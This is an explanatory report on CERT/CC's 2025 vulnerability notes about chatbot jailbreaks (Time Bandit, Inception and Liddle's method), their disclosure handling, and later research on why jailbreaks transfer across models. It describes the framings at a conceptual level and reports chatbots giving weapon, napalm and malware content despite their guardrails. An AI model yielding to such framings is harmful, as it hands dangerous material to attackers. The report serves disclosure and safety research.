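# CERT/CC's 2025 vulnerability notes on jailbreaks that worked across AI chatbots

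## How CERT/CC handles a flaw that affects many companies

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a team at Carnegie Mellon University that receives reports of security flaws, passes them to the companies responsible and publishes notes about them. In 2025 it published two notes on AI chatbots. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) came out in January and covered only OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) followed in April and listed eight services from eight companies, including ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. Both notes describe jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce content its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. The April jailbreaks worked on rival chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT/CC handled them with a procedure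 it had built for ordinary software, and the notes are easy to misread without knowing that procedure and its vocabulary.

### Jailbreaks, program bugs and prompt injection

A chatbot's guardrails are the training, filters and rules that make it refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets around them just by framing a request in a way they fail to catch, without a stolen password or special software. The attacker receives the forbidden text, and any harm comes later, from what they do with it.

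A jailbreak is a different sort of fault from a bug in program code. An engineer can find the faulty line of code, perhaps one that fails to check the length of an input, correct it and run the old attack again to confirm that it no longer works. A language model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour comes from numerical parameters that training has fitted to enormous quantities of text. Its refusals are strong tendencies, so a prompt may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. *Securing AI*, a 2022 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew this contrast for machine learning in general, tracing its flaws to data and ordinary software flaws to a programmer's logic. The vendor, the company that runs the chatbot, can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but a new rewording may still get through. Unlike most software makers, the vendor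 runs its product on its own servers, so a change reaches every user at once and nobody has to install anything.

Specialists disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, which may be implicit. A company's rule against giving out weapon instructions is arguably such a policy, so a jailbreak that gets around it would count as a vulnerability, whatever causes the failure. By contrast, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) treats flaws in machine-learning models as a separate problem from software vulnerabilities. It describes the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc, with no settled process for disclosing or addressing them.

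People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in outside content hijack a model. For example, a stranger might send a user an e-mail containing an instruction to the assistant that summarises the user's messages. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's instruction as one stream of text, and may follow the stranger's instruction. The user is then the victim, and can lose private data or find that the assistant has acted against their wishes, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Both weaknesses are hard to remove for good. *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, the AI security company Preamble's account of its own work, says that Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and that the weakness was still there months later because the GPT-3 model allowed no quick fix.

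### Why a neutral coordinator helps

CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Defense Department. CERT/CC's notes list the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, as their sponsor. The team dates from 1988, and Carnegie Mellon describes it as the world's first computer security incident response team. It does not sell chatbots. It is also not a regulator, and it cannot order a company to fix a flaw or even to answer a message.

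CERT/CC is most clearly useful when one flaw affects competing companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (2026), the person who finds a flaw often reports it to one vendor and never checks whether other products share it. Someone who did check would have to find the right contact at every company, make the same case to each and persuade them all to accept one publication date. If one company announced its fix early, attackers would learn what to try on the others. Vendors are badly placed to do this work themselves, because a company that passed the report on would reveal its own product's flaw to its rivals.

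Dealing with vendors one at a time also leaves each of them to judge its own case. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that the developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. A finder with fewer connections is unlikely to get a better response. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI security reporting, concludes that the field needs an independent third party to oversee incident reports and guide the organisations involved. That role would be wider than CERT/CC's, which is to coordinate the cases that people bring to it.

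### From report to published note

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected vendors about a flaw privately, giving them time to act, and then publishing it. At CERT/CC, the process begins when the finder submits a web form, with or without an account on *VINCE*, the web platform that CERT/CC, finders and vendors have used since May 2020 to exchange reports and statements. By submitting the form, the finder accepts CERT/CC's final say over coordination and over what appears on its site. The finder still owns the information and, according to CERT/CC's guide to the process, can publish it elsewhere at any time.

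CERT/CC's analysts try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or because they lack the time. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the decision also depends on whether the team can add value by coordinating. This may be why CERT/CC published the April 2025 note even though it rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. It thought the risk was greater because so many services shared the weakness.

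If the analysts accept the case, they contact the vendors and pass on the finder's name and contact details unless the finder has asked them not to. On VINCE, an administrator at each company controls which security staff belong to its vendor group. CERT/CC relies on these administrators to keep the membership current, and it disables an account when e-mail to that address bounces permanently. A notice can therefore go to a company without reaching anyone who would act on it. CERT/CC may also share the details before publication with outsiders, including trusted experts, operators of critical infrastructure and its sponsors.

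CERT/CC asks each vendor to check whether the report is accurate. If the vendor replies, the two work together on a fix and on warning downstream vendors, the companies whose products depend on the flawed one. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream companies itself, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes anyway.

The default period is 45 days, and CERT/CC publishes when it ends whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, effective 9 October 2000, and the current policy opens in almost the same words. CERT/CC considers 45 days a difficult deadline for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would achieve anything. It also thinks waiting indefinitely is dangerous, because people who find flaws and see no responsible disclosure often feel they must publish on their own to make the vendor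 act. CERT/CC will probably shorten the period if there is evidence that attackers are already using a flaw, and will lengthen it if fixing the flaw requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. Retraining a large model might justify a similar extension, but the policy does not mention it.

It is somewhat unclear when the disclosure period starts, because the policy counts from the initial report and the process guide counts from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference may be a few days with one vendor, but it can matter a good deal with eight because a single note covers them all. A company that CERT/CC reaches a month after the others may have only two weeks left.

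A week or two before the chosen publication date, CERT/CC usually shares a draft with the vendors and the finder for comment. The published vulnerability note describes the flaw, its possible consequences and any remedy, followed by an entry for each vendor. Each entry contains the vendor status, a one- or two-word label, and the vendor statement, which the company supplies. CERT/CC reproduces these statements verbatim, apart from rare small corrections, even when a company disputes the rest of the note. It can add its own comment underneath.

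A vendor can change its status or statement on VINCE after the note is published, and the new version appears in the note as soon as CERT/CC approves it. This means a company that missed the deadline can still add its response. Each note shows a revision number and the date of its last update, so readers can see that it has changed.

### Affected, Not Affected and Unknown

The three possible vendor statuses rest on very different amounts of evidence. CERT/CC marks a vendor Affected when it has strong evidence, such as first-hand knowledge or the vendor's own acknowledgement. The status stays after a repair, so it does not mean that an attack still works. CERT/CC's *For Vendors*, as it read in January 2026, tells companies to choose Affected for products they have already fixed, products they no longer support and flaws they have decided not to fix, so that customers can judge past and remaining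 risk.

Unless it has strong evidence to the contrary, CERT/CC accepts a vendor's claim to be Not Affected. *For Vendors* reserves the label for products to which the flaw never applied, and warns that a company recommending any action in response to the report will find the label very difficult to justify. By that standard, a chatbot company could not claim the label merely because it had since blocked the jailbreak. Vendors may not have had access to this wording in spring 2025.

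Unknown is the default status. It can mean that CERT/CC notified the company and heard nothing, received a reply that nobody has processed yet, or never made contact, possibly because it could not find a security address with reasonable effort. A company can also choose Unknown, and *For Vendors* recommends it to those that are still investigating, need more time, or use different internal definitions and would rather point to their own advisory.

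The label "Unknown" therefore doesn't indicate whether a chatbot resisted a jailbreak, or whether the company cooperated or fixed the flaw. Other fields in the entry narrow the possibilities a little. A notification date normally means that CERT/CC contacted the vendor, although it sometimes marks the day the vendor contacted CERT/CC or the earliest day the vendor evidently knew of the flaw. Many entries also include a standard line saying that CERT/CC has received no statement from the vendor. That line can appear even when the vendor has commented publicly. In the January 2025 note, CERT/CC quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and reports that OpenAI has mitigated the flaw, yet OpenAI's entry reads "Unknown", with no statement received.

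When a note covers more than one flaw, a vendor can have a separate status for each. The April note lists separate statuses for its two jailbreaks, and the overall label at the top of a vendor's entry can differ from the status for one of them.

### CVE identifiers and CSAF files

A CVE identifier is a public serial number that security tools use to track a single vulnerability. It lets a vendor's advisory and a customer's scanning program refer to the same flaw even if they describe it differently. Certain organisations, many of them vendors, can issue these numbers. CERT/CC wants every eligible flaw it coordinates to receive one, and gives a vendor with that authority the first chance to assign it. CERT/CC assigns the number itself when no affected vendor has the authority, when a vendor declines, or when a case involves several companies and it is unclear which should act. The record then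 goes to the public CVE List and to the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST maintains.

Neither of the 2025 notes lists a CVE identifier. CERT/CC could apparently have assigned them in April under the rule for cases with several vendors, but that rule applies only to eligible flaws, and there is no agreement on whether a model's behaviour can be eligible. CISA, CERT/CC's sponsor, argues that AI is software and that AI engineers must adopt identifiers such as CVE. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, would reserve CVE identifiers for applications and frameworks. It argues that the vulnerabilities lie in the code around a model, such as session handling, and that the model's statistical behaviours need different treatment. Jailbreaks are hard to classify this way because a commercial chatbot is both a model and an application.

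A missing identifier matters less for a chatbot than for installed software, because the customer has no patch to apply. But scanning tools draw on databases of known vulnerabilities and can easily miss a flaw that has no identifier, so a company deciding which chatbots its staff may use would probably learn of the flaw only by reading the note.

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format for publishing security advisories. CPO Magazine, reporting on US government guidance for vendors, says the format guarantees that a disclosure is machine-readable. Both 2025 notes link to a CSAF version. Programs can use these files to collect advisories from many publishers automatically, but a program that reads only the status field will record "Unknown" for OpenAI in January and miss the spokesperson's comment. The notes give no numerical severity score because CERT/CC stopped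 providing scores under CVSS, the usual system, when it launched VINCE.

### AI cases before 2025

CERT/CC had some preparation for the 2025 jailbreaks. In August 2024 its staff published a paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Earlier that year, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill of the Software Engineering Institute presented lessons from running the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. The team began work in August 2023 and became fully operational that October. It focused on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use, rather than consumer chatbots.

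Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) gives as its first lesson that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. McIlvenny used "vulnerabilities" to mean both traditional software flaws and weaknesses that an attacker exploits in the machine learning itself. The two researchers thought existing security processes were mature enough to build on and should evolve for AI. Their view supports sending AI flaws through the established channels, as CERT/CC did with the jailbreaks. They also said that the complexity of AI systems made it harder to assess a report and trace its cause, and that adequate tools for finding vulnerabilities did not yet exist. McIlvenny expected that at least a fifth of the team's structure would need to change.

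CERT/CC also worried about the companies receiving the reports. Its undated page *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems from a 2014 and 2015 study of internet-connected devices, and CERT/CC later extended it to AI. The page describes new vendors who are unready to receive reports from outsiders, either because they are small and have no response team or because their engineering skill is in another field. Many are surprised that disclosure happens at all, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief. These observations come largely from device makers and may not apply to a well-funded AI laboratory with a security department. CERT/CC is more tentative about AI. Its conversations with AI developers have been even more varied than those with device makers, and it does not always know what disclosure policy the developers expect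 or what "fixing" a vulnerability in an AI system would mean.

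## Time Bandit, the January 2025 note on ChatGPT

The January note, VU#733789, covers only ChatGPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot running on its GPT-4o model. David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, had found a way around its guardrails that became known as Time Bandit. Because only one vendor was involved, CERT/CC did not have to coordinate rival companies or negotiate a shared publication date, which made the case a fairly easy test of its procedure for handling a jailbreak. Even so, CERT/CC called the flaw mitigated while the jailbreak still worked in tests by the press.

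### How the historical setting worked

Besides the note, the main account of Time Bandit is a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, which interviewed Kuszmar and ran its own tests. Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* reprints that report in full. Kuszmar told BleepingComputer that GPT-4o could determine the current date only by running code, and otherwise relied on the prompt. An attacker could therefore set a conversation in the past and keep it there.

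According to CERT/CC, the attacker starts by asking ChatGPT about a particular historical event or period, or by having it pretend to assist with one, and then gradually moves to a forbidden subject. Each prompt has to stay within the chosen period, or ChatGPT detects it as malicious and removes it.

CERT/CC attributes the effect to "time line confusion" and "procedural ambiguity" without defining either. BleepingComputer explains the first as the model being unable to tell past, present and future apart, and the second as phrasing that makes it unclear how the model will apply its rules. According to SC Media, a security trade publication, the combination led ChatGPT to respond as if to someone from, for example, the 1700s, while still drawing on modern knowledge of programming or nuclear weapons.

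These accounts describe how the chatbot behaved, and neither CERT/CC nor BleepingComputer reports a test of what caused the behaviour. Kuszmar linked it to his hypothesis about emergent intelligence and awareness, but explaining the flaw doesn't require such a large claim. Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests in the forms they usually take, and a question that looks like a history lesson may not have resembled those forms closely enough.

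The attacker could reach this state in two ways, which the note numbers as separate vulnerabilities. One was to prompt ChatGPT directly. The other was to have ChatGPT search the web for information about a historical setting, keep later searches within that period, and eventually ask direct questions about the forbidden subject. The search route required the user to log in, but CERT/CC got the direct route to work without an account. That makes the direct route more troublesome, since OpenAI has less control over users who have no account to suspend.

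CERT/CC was concerned about misuse on a large scale. It thought that, besides getting instructions for making weapons or drugs, a motivated attacker could mass-produce phishing e-mails and malware and hide the activity behind a legitimate service. The note cites no case of anyone doing so. BleepingComputer showed that producing malware was feasible, at least in theory, by getting ChatGPT to give steps and code for polymorphic malware, which rewrites itself to avoid detection, supposedly for a programmer living in 1789. In other tests, the site and Kuszmar obtained sensitive material on weapons and nuclear topics. BleepingComputer's report does not assess whether any of these instructions would have worked.

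### CERT/CC's own test

CERT/CC's analysts reproduced the jailbreak that Kuszmar reported. ChatGPT removed their prompt, told them that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC reports getting this result several times in a row, and found that the jailbreak succeeded more often with a historical setting in the 1800s or 1900s.

Part of ChatGPT correctly recognised the prompt as forbidden, but the language model still answered it. The most likely explanation is that a separate filter deleted the prompt from the conversation after the model had already received it. If so, Time Bandit was partly a fault in how OpenAI had connected its filter to its model. Such a fault is closer to an ordinary program bug than to the statistical weakness behind most jailbreaks, and an engineer could fix it by making the filter stop the answer as well. The model would still be vulnerable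 to the historical trick whenever the filter missed a prompt.

The test shows that the flaw was real, but little else. The note does not give the number of attempts, the share that failed, the dates, or the subjects the analysts asked about. For most software, one successful attack is sufficient evidence, but a chatbot's refusals are less predictable, so only the attack's success rate before and after a repair can show whether the repair helped. CERT/CC published no such rate.

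### Kuszmar's attempts to report the flaw

Kuszmar came across the problem in November 2024 while doing interpretability research, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. According to BleepingComputer, he tried to tell OpenAI but could not reach anyone. He was referred to Bugcrowd, an outside company that runs OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. He did not report it there because he considered the flaw and the information it could release too sensitive to share with a third party.

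CERT/CC is also a third party and can pass a report on before publication. Kuszmar may have been more comfortable with a government-sponsored team than with a commercial platform. Bugcrowd might not have accepted the report anyway, since a bounty covers only flaws within its stated scope.

He also approached CISA, the FBI and other government agencies, and told BleepingComputer that they didn't help him. This is surprising in CISA's case, because it sponsors CERT/CC's notes and might refer someone who reports a flaw in a widely used product to CERT/CC. Kuszmar said of these weeks, "it felt like I was physically being crushed to death."

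Much of this story comes from Kuszmar alone. BleepingComputer's report includes no reply from the agencies. A German news report, heise online's *ChatGPT*, states more bluntly that OpenAI and various US authorities did not listen to him, but it draws on the same interview. There is better evidence that OpenAI was hard to reach, because BleepingComputer tried to contact the company on Kuszmar's behalf in December and received no response.

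Tenable (2025), a security company, had a similar experience in the same month. It wanted to report that a website could recognise ChatGPT's search tool and show it a page containing a prompt injection, while showing other visitors a harmless page. Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. A week later it sent the full report to an e-mail address it had learned of through a different vulnerability.

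OpenAI therefore had a way to receive reports directly in December 2024, but researchers who asked were not necessarily told about it. Tenable could learn of it from another case, while a freelance researcher with a single flaw to report probably had no other case to learn from. By April 2025, OpenAI's public contact file for security researchers listed Bugcrowd first and an e-mail address for disclosures below it. It is unclear whether the file already gave that address when Kuszmar was looking.

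After BleepingComputer failed to contact OpenAI itself, it referred Kuszmar to VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform, and CERT/CC reached the company. CERT/CC probably had nothing to tell OpenAI that Kuszmar and the journalists could not, so its advantage was presumably an established contact or a name that OpenAI's security staff recognised.

### From notification to publication

CERT/CC lists 16 December 2024 as the date OpenAI was notified, and it published the note on 30 January 2025, exactly the default 45 days later. Unless Kuszmar filed his report on 16 December itself, CERT/CC evidently counted the 45 days from its first contact with OpenAI and not from his report.

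CERT/CC kept to its default of 45 days, although the period included Christmas and New Year and so gave OpenAI fewer working days than usual. Kuszmar had found the flaw at some point in November, between 16 and 45 days before CERT/CC's notice reached OpenAI. If it was 45 days, the search for a working channel took as long as the disclosure period.

BleepingComputer cooperated with the timetable by holding its report until the note came out. It knew about the flaw in December, early enough to approach OpenAI, and could have published then. CERT/CC's machine-readable file lists the note's first release at 14:43 UTC on 30 January. At 7:42 that evening, Kohler (2025), of the IT centre at RWTH Aachen University, posted a link to the article on a mailing list under the article's headline. CERT/CC kept editing the note after its release, and had reached the fourth revision by 20:32 UTC.

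Kuszmar had resorted to talking to journalists, who sent him back to the official process. A less patient news site might have published an article about Time Bandit before OpenAI had heard of it.

### The claim that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw

In the note's "Solution" section, CERT/CC writes that OpenAI has mitigated the vulnerability and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson. The spokesperson says that developing models safely is very important to OpenAI, thanks the recipient for disclosing the findings, and says the company is constantly working to make its models "safer and more robust against exploits, including jailbreaks" while keeping them useful.

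OpenAI's statement in the note does not mention Time Bandit or any repair. OpenAI gave BleepingComputer almost the same statement, but with thanks to "the researcher" instead of "you", so it was probably a standard reply to inquiries. The claim of mitigation was written by CERT/CC, which may well have heard it from OpenAI privately, but the note does not describe what OpenAI changed or when, or report any retest after the change.

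BleepingComputer tested the jailbreak again and reported, in an article published alongside the note, that it had still worked the day before, so on 29 January at the latest. The site saw only some mitigations, such as the deletion of prompts that tried to exploit the flaw, but said there might be others it was unaware of. It also learned that OpenAI was still adding improvements against this and other jailbreaks but could not commit to a date for fixing them fully.

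Both accounts can be true, because in security work, mitigating a flaw means reducing the risk from it, and a mitigated flaw may still be exploitable. But the only measure BleepingComputer could identify was the deletion of prompts, and CERT/CC had seen ChatGPT delete prompts and answer them anyway. If that was the mitigation, it had already failed in the test the note describes. OpenAI could have made a more effective change in the last hours before publication, but its refusal to name a date for a full fix makes this unlikely, so "partly mitigated" would have been a safer description.

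Incomplete fixes were not unusual for chatbots at the time. In its article on the note, SecurityWeek wrote that many ChatGPT jailbreaks had stopped working over the years but that researchers kept finding new ones. The article also covered tests by the security firm Kela in which Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL model produced material for developing ransomware.

### Why OpenAI's entry reads Unknown

The vendor entry at the end of the note seems to belong to a different case. CERT/CC marks OpenAI's status as "Unknown", both overall and for each of the two routes, and lists no statement from the company.

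OpenAI's entry has no statement, apparently because the company sent the spokesperson's words as a general comment and not as text for the entry. CERT/CC printed them under "Solution".

The Unknown status is harder to justify. CERT/CC's analysts had made the jailbreak work on ChatGPT themselves, and first-hand evidence like that normally gets a vendor labeled Affected. The note also states that OpenAI mitigated the flaw, which implies that ChatGPT had it, and vendors keep the Affected label after a fix. The simplest explanation is that nobody at OpenAI or CERT/CC changed the default, although the entry would look the same if OpenAI had chosen Unknown itself.

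OpenAI had at least sent CERT/CC a comment and had apparently done some work on the problem, though someone who read only the entry would conclude that the company had ignored CERT/CC. Reading only the "Solution" paragraph could lead to the opposite mistake of thinking the matter was closed.

### The July 2026 revision

CERT/CC issued a fifth revision on 27 July 2026, almost eighteen months after the fourth. It left the account of the flaw and the sentence on mitigation unchanged. The references include BleepingComputer's report, which describes tests that cast doubt on the mitigation sentence.

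The machine-readable CSAF file for this revision omits OpenAI's status. CERT/CC supports only two statuses in the format, known affected and known not affected, so the file can't list a vendor as Unknown, and its list of products is empty. OpenAI's name appears only in the running text, so a program that collects vendor statuses from the file would record nothing for the company.

The references also include *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), an article published on 14 July in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. It describes several systemic weaknesses that let Kuszmar get dangerous instructions out of nearly all the major language models. He wants companies to slow deployment and be more open, and he calls for large-scale safety research before society relies on these systems any further. AInauten News (2026) reprinted an extract under the same title, including the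 opening, in which Kuszmar and a colleague, Matthew Gore-Kormanik, chat with Darth Vader in a game of Fortnite. The character soon explains how to count cards at blackjack and how to make napalm.

Kuszmar's argument had broadened considerably since January 2025, when there was little evidence of an industry-wide problem. BleepingComputer reported that he had also tried Time Bandit on Google's Gemini at the time, but got past its safeguards only to a limited degree and did not get the specific detail that ChatGPT gave. CERT/CC's January note has no entry for Google. The listing for Kuszmar's newsletter on Ghost's *Research, Analysis, and Opinions on AI and LLMs* credits him with three more discoveries, called Inception, 1899 and Severance. Inception is one of the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April note.

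## Why the same wording worked on rival chatbots

CERT/CC published its second chatbot note, VU#667211, on 25 April 2025 and last revised it four days later. The note describes two jailbreaks. Kuszmar, who had found Time Bandit, reported the first and named it Inception. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which has no name. Because both worked on services from several companies, CERT/CC concluded that many popular AI systems share a "systemic weakness". The note contains little evidence for this conclusion, but other researchers' experiments support much of it.

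### The two techniques and the services they affected

In the Inception jailbreak, the attacker asks the chatbot to imagine a fictitious scenario, then builds a second scenario within it where the chatbot acts as though it had no guardrails. The attacker gets the forbidden content by continuing to prompt inside the second scenario. In the machine-readable version of the note, CERT/CC adds that the model imagines itself as a character in a structured environment, and that the attacker bypasses the guardrails by layering context.

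In Liddle's method, the attacker asks the chatbot how it should not reply in a certain context, then asks it to respond as normal, and goes back and forth between forbidden questions and ordinary ones. CERT/CC does not explain why this works. It may work because a description of the wrong answer already contains part of that answer, which the model can then continue. In the machine-readable version, CERT/CC describes the attacker as posing as another AI and uses the term prompt injection, but the method is a jailbreak because the user is the attacker.

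CERT/CC lists eight services for Inception: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Grok (which it attributes to Twitter/X), Meta AI and Mistral AI. Its list for Liddle's method is the same except that it omits Meta AI, and CERT/CC doesn't explain the difference. Liddle's method may have failed on Meta AI, or perhaps nobody tried it there. The Inception list also conflicts with DeepSeek's vendor entry further down, which gives its status for Inception as Not Affected.

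### What the note can establish

CERT/CC's evidence for a systemic weakness is the wording of the prompts. It writes in its overview that each jailbreak worked on multiple models with "almost the exact same syntax", but omits "almost" in the description that follows. Either way, an attacker with a working prompt for one service could try it on the others with little effort, and a repair at one company would leave the rest exposed. That is a good enough reason to cover all the affected services in a single note, but it doesn't explain why the prompts worked.

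"Systemic" could mean that the weakness is widespread or that it has a common cause. The two lists weakly support the first reading. The note has no success rates, so a service that was jailbroken once in twenty attempts would look the same as one that was jailbroken every time. It also leaves out who ran the tests, when they ran them, and which model versions they tested, although several of these services offered more than one model. In January CERT/CC had described reproducing Time Bandit itself, but it reports no such test in this note.

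CERT/CC does not specify how much of the wording stayed the same from one chatbot to another. Both techniques take several messages, and the follow-ups presumably depended on each chatbot's previous answer. CERT/CC also does not mention any service that resisted. If the finders tried only eight chatbots and all eight failed, that suggests a general weakness more strongly than eight failures out of twenty. The eight were not fully independent either, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so a prompt that worked on ChatGPT was more likely to work on Copilot.

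A list of affected products, however long, cannot show a common cause. To show one, researchers have to measure how the success rate changes when they reframe a request but keep its content, or compare success rates across models whose similarity is known.

### Refusal training and unusual framings

Companies teach a model to refuse largely by example, and the examples cover only some of the ways a person might ask for something harmful. The model may answer a request in an unfamiliar form because its general ability to understand language extends further than its training to refuse. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation. If several companies used similar examples, their models would have similar gaps, and the same unusual framing could work on all of them.

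*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) gave an early, simple demonstration by rewording harmful requests as questions about the past. The same change may also have contributed to Time Bandit. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with up to 20 rewordings of each. The extra attempts raised the second figure, but they are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Future-tense versions worked less well. Adding past-tense examples to the training of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made it possible to defend against the trick, which is fairly direct evidence that the lack of such examples had caused the problem.

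The closest test of CERT/CC's claim about rival chatbots came seven months after the note. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and sent them to 25 models from nine companies. They gave every model the same prompts, once each, with no follow-up. Twenty hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The team then had a model convert 1,200 prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, which raised their average success rate from 8.08% to 43.07%.

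The companies in the study include every one on CERT/CC's Inception list except Microsoft. Their results on the 1,200 benchmark prompts were as follows.

| Company | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

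Verse made attacks more successful against every company, so a single change of style can defeat guardrails that different companies trained separately. But a vulnerability note could accurately list all seven companies as affected without showing that the same prompts succeeded about fourteen times as often on DeepSeek's models as on Anthropic's. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

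The absolute rates deserve some caution because the three models that judged the answers were also among the 25 under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. A large error is unlikely, though, because human annotators checked 600 of the outputs and agreed strongly with the judges. The team used the models' standard developer interfaces, so the results may differ from those of the consumer chatbots that CERT/CC listed. The team also didn't determine whether the poems' metre, metaphor or storytelling was responsible.

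That last point matters for Inception, which relies on storytelling rather than verse. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up with 40 fictional tales, again reports high success across model families from a single prompt. It attributes the tales' success partly to a different weakness, competing objectives, in which the instruction to carry out a task conflicts with the rule to refuse. Inception probably exploits both weaknesses, because its nested scenes make the request look unfamiliar and give the chatbot a role that conflicts with refusing.

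### Similar training data and shared representations

Rival companies do not coordinate their safety training, yet they leave the same gaps. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of past-tense jailbreaks on models that handle images as well as text, attributes this to how developers assemble their refusal examples. People normally make harmful requests in the present tense, so most of the examples are in the present tense too, and any model trained on them will be vulnerable to past-tense requests. The argument is plausible and fits the GPT-3.5 Turbo repair, but it is hard to check for commercial chatbots because their developers keep most of their training data private.

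There is also evidence that models are alike in more than their refusal examples. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and prompts that it treats as related get similar numbers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether models that represent text in similar ways are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They used 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all with public parameters, and combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

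To measure similarity, they gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours inside that model. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighbour links in two models, their similarity is |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|, the share of all links found in both. A score of 1 would mean that every prompt has the same neighbours in both models. Because the prompts are harmless, the score should not simply reflect a shared tendency to refuse.

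The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Among the 380 pairings, no highly similar pair had weak transfer. But some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

The team then deliberately made models more alike. It trained a model from one family to imitate another family's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in some of the first model's own refusals to preserve its guardrails. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, although the imitator had not been trained on any of that model's answers to harmful requests. Ordinary training data can therefore give two models common weaknesses. Commercial chatbots learn from much of the same public text, so they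 may well share weaknesses for the same reason, but outsiders cannot check this because they cannot measure the chatbots' internal representations.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a flaw in models' representations, and not merely because safety training fails to generalise. Their experiments are compatible with both explanations. How a model represents text could determine which framings its refusal training fails to cover. If so, models with similar representations would miss the same framings. Adding examples of a missed framing to the training would still teach a model to refuse it, as it did for requests phrased in the past tense.

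Some jailbreaks transfer well between models, and others hardly transfer at all. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites an earlier result in which prompts optimised by computer on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and the first Claude. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent and much less successful attempt, using attack images built on a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 26% of the time with the image and 24% without any attack, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 20% of the time with the image and 30% without it. The study suggests that the small model was too unlike its targets, as the work on representations would predict. Inception and Liddle's method have an advantage because they use ordinary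 language and rely on the ability to follow a user's account of a situation, which every commercial chatbot needs.

Safety training has also changed since the note. According to OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the company used refusal training for o3 but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. If similar refusal training helped jailbreaks transfer in April 2025, models from companies that have since adopted different methods should differ more in how they respond to the same jailbreaks. Tests from 2026 do show large differences, but they cannot establish whether the change in training caused them.

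### Multi-turn attacks in 2025 and 2026

Most of these studies score a single answer to a single prompt, but CERT/CC's two jailbreaks depend on continued prompting. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens after the first jailbreak succeeds. Across 15 models, most of them old by now, follow-up questions on the same harmful subject got harmful answers 53% to 65% of the time on average, depending on the original attack. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the rate was much lower, at 10% to 18%. An attacker who has set up Inception's inner scenario probably benefits in a similar way, because the earlier answers remain in the conversation.

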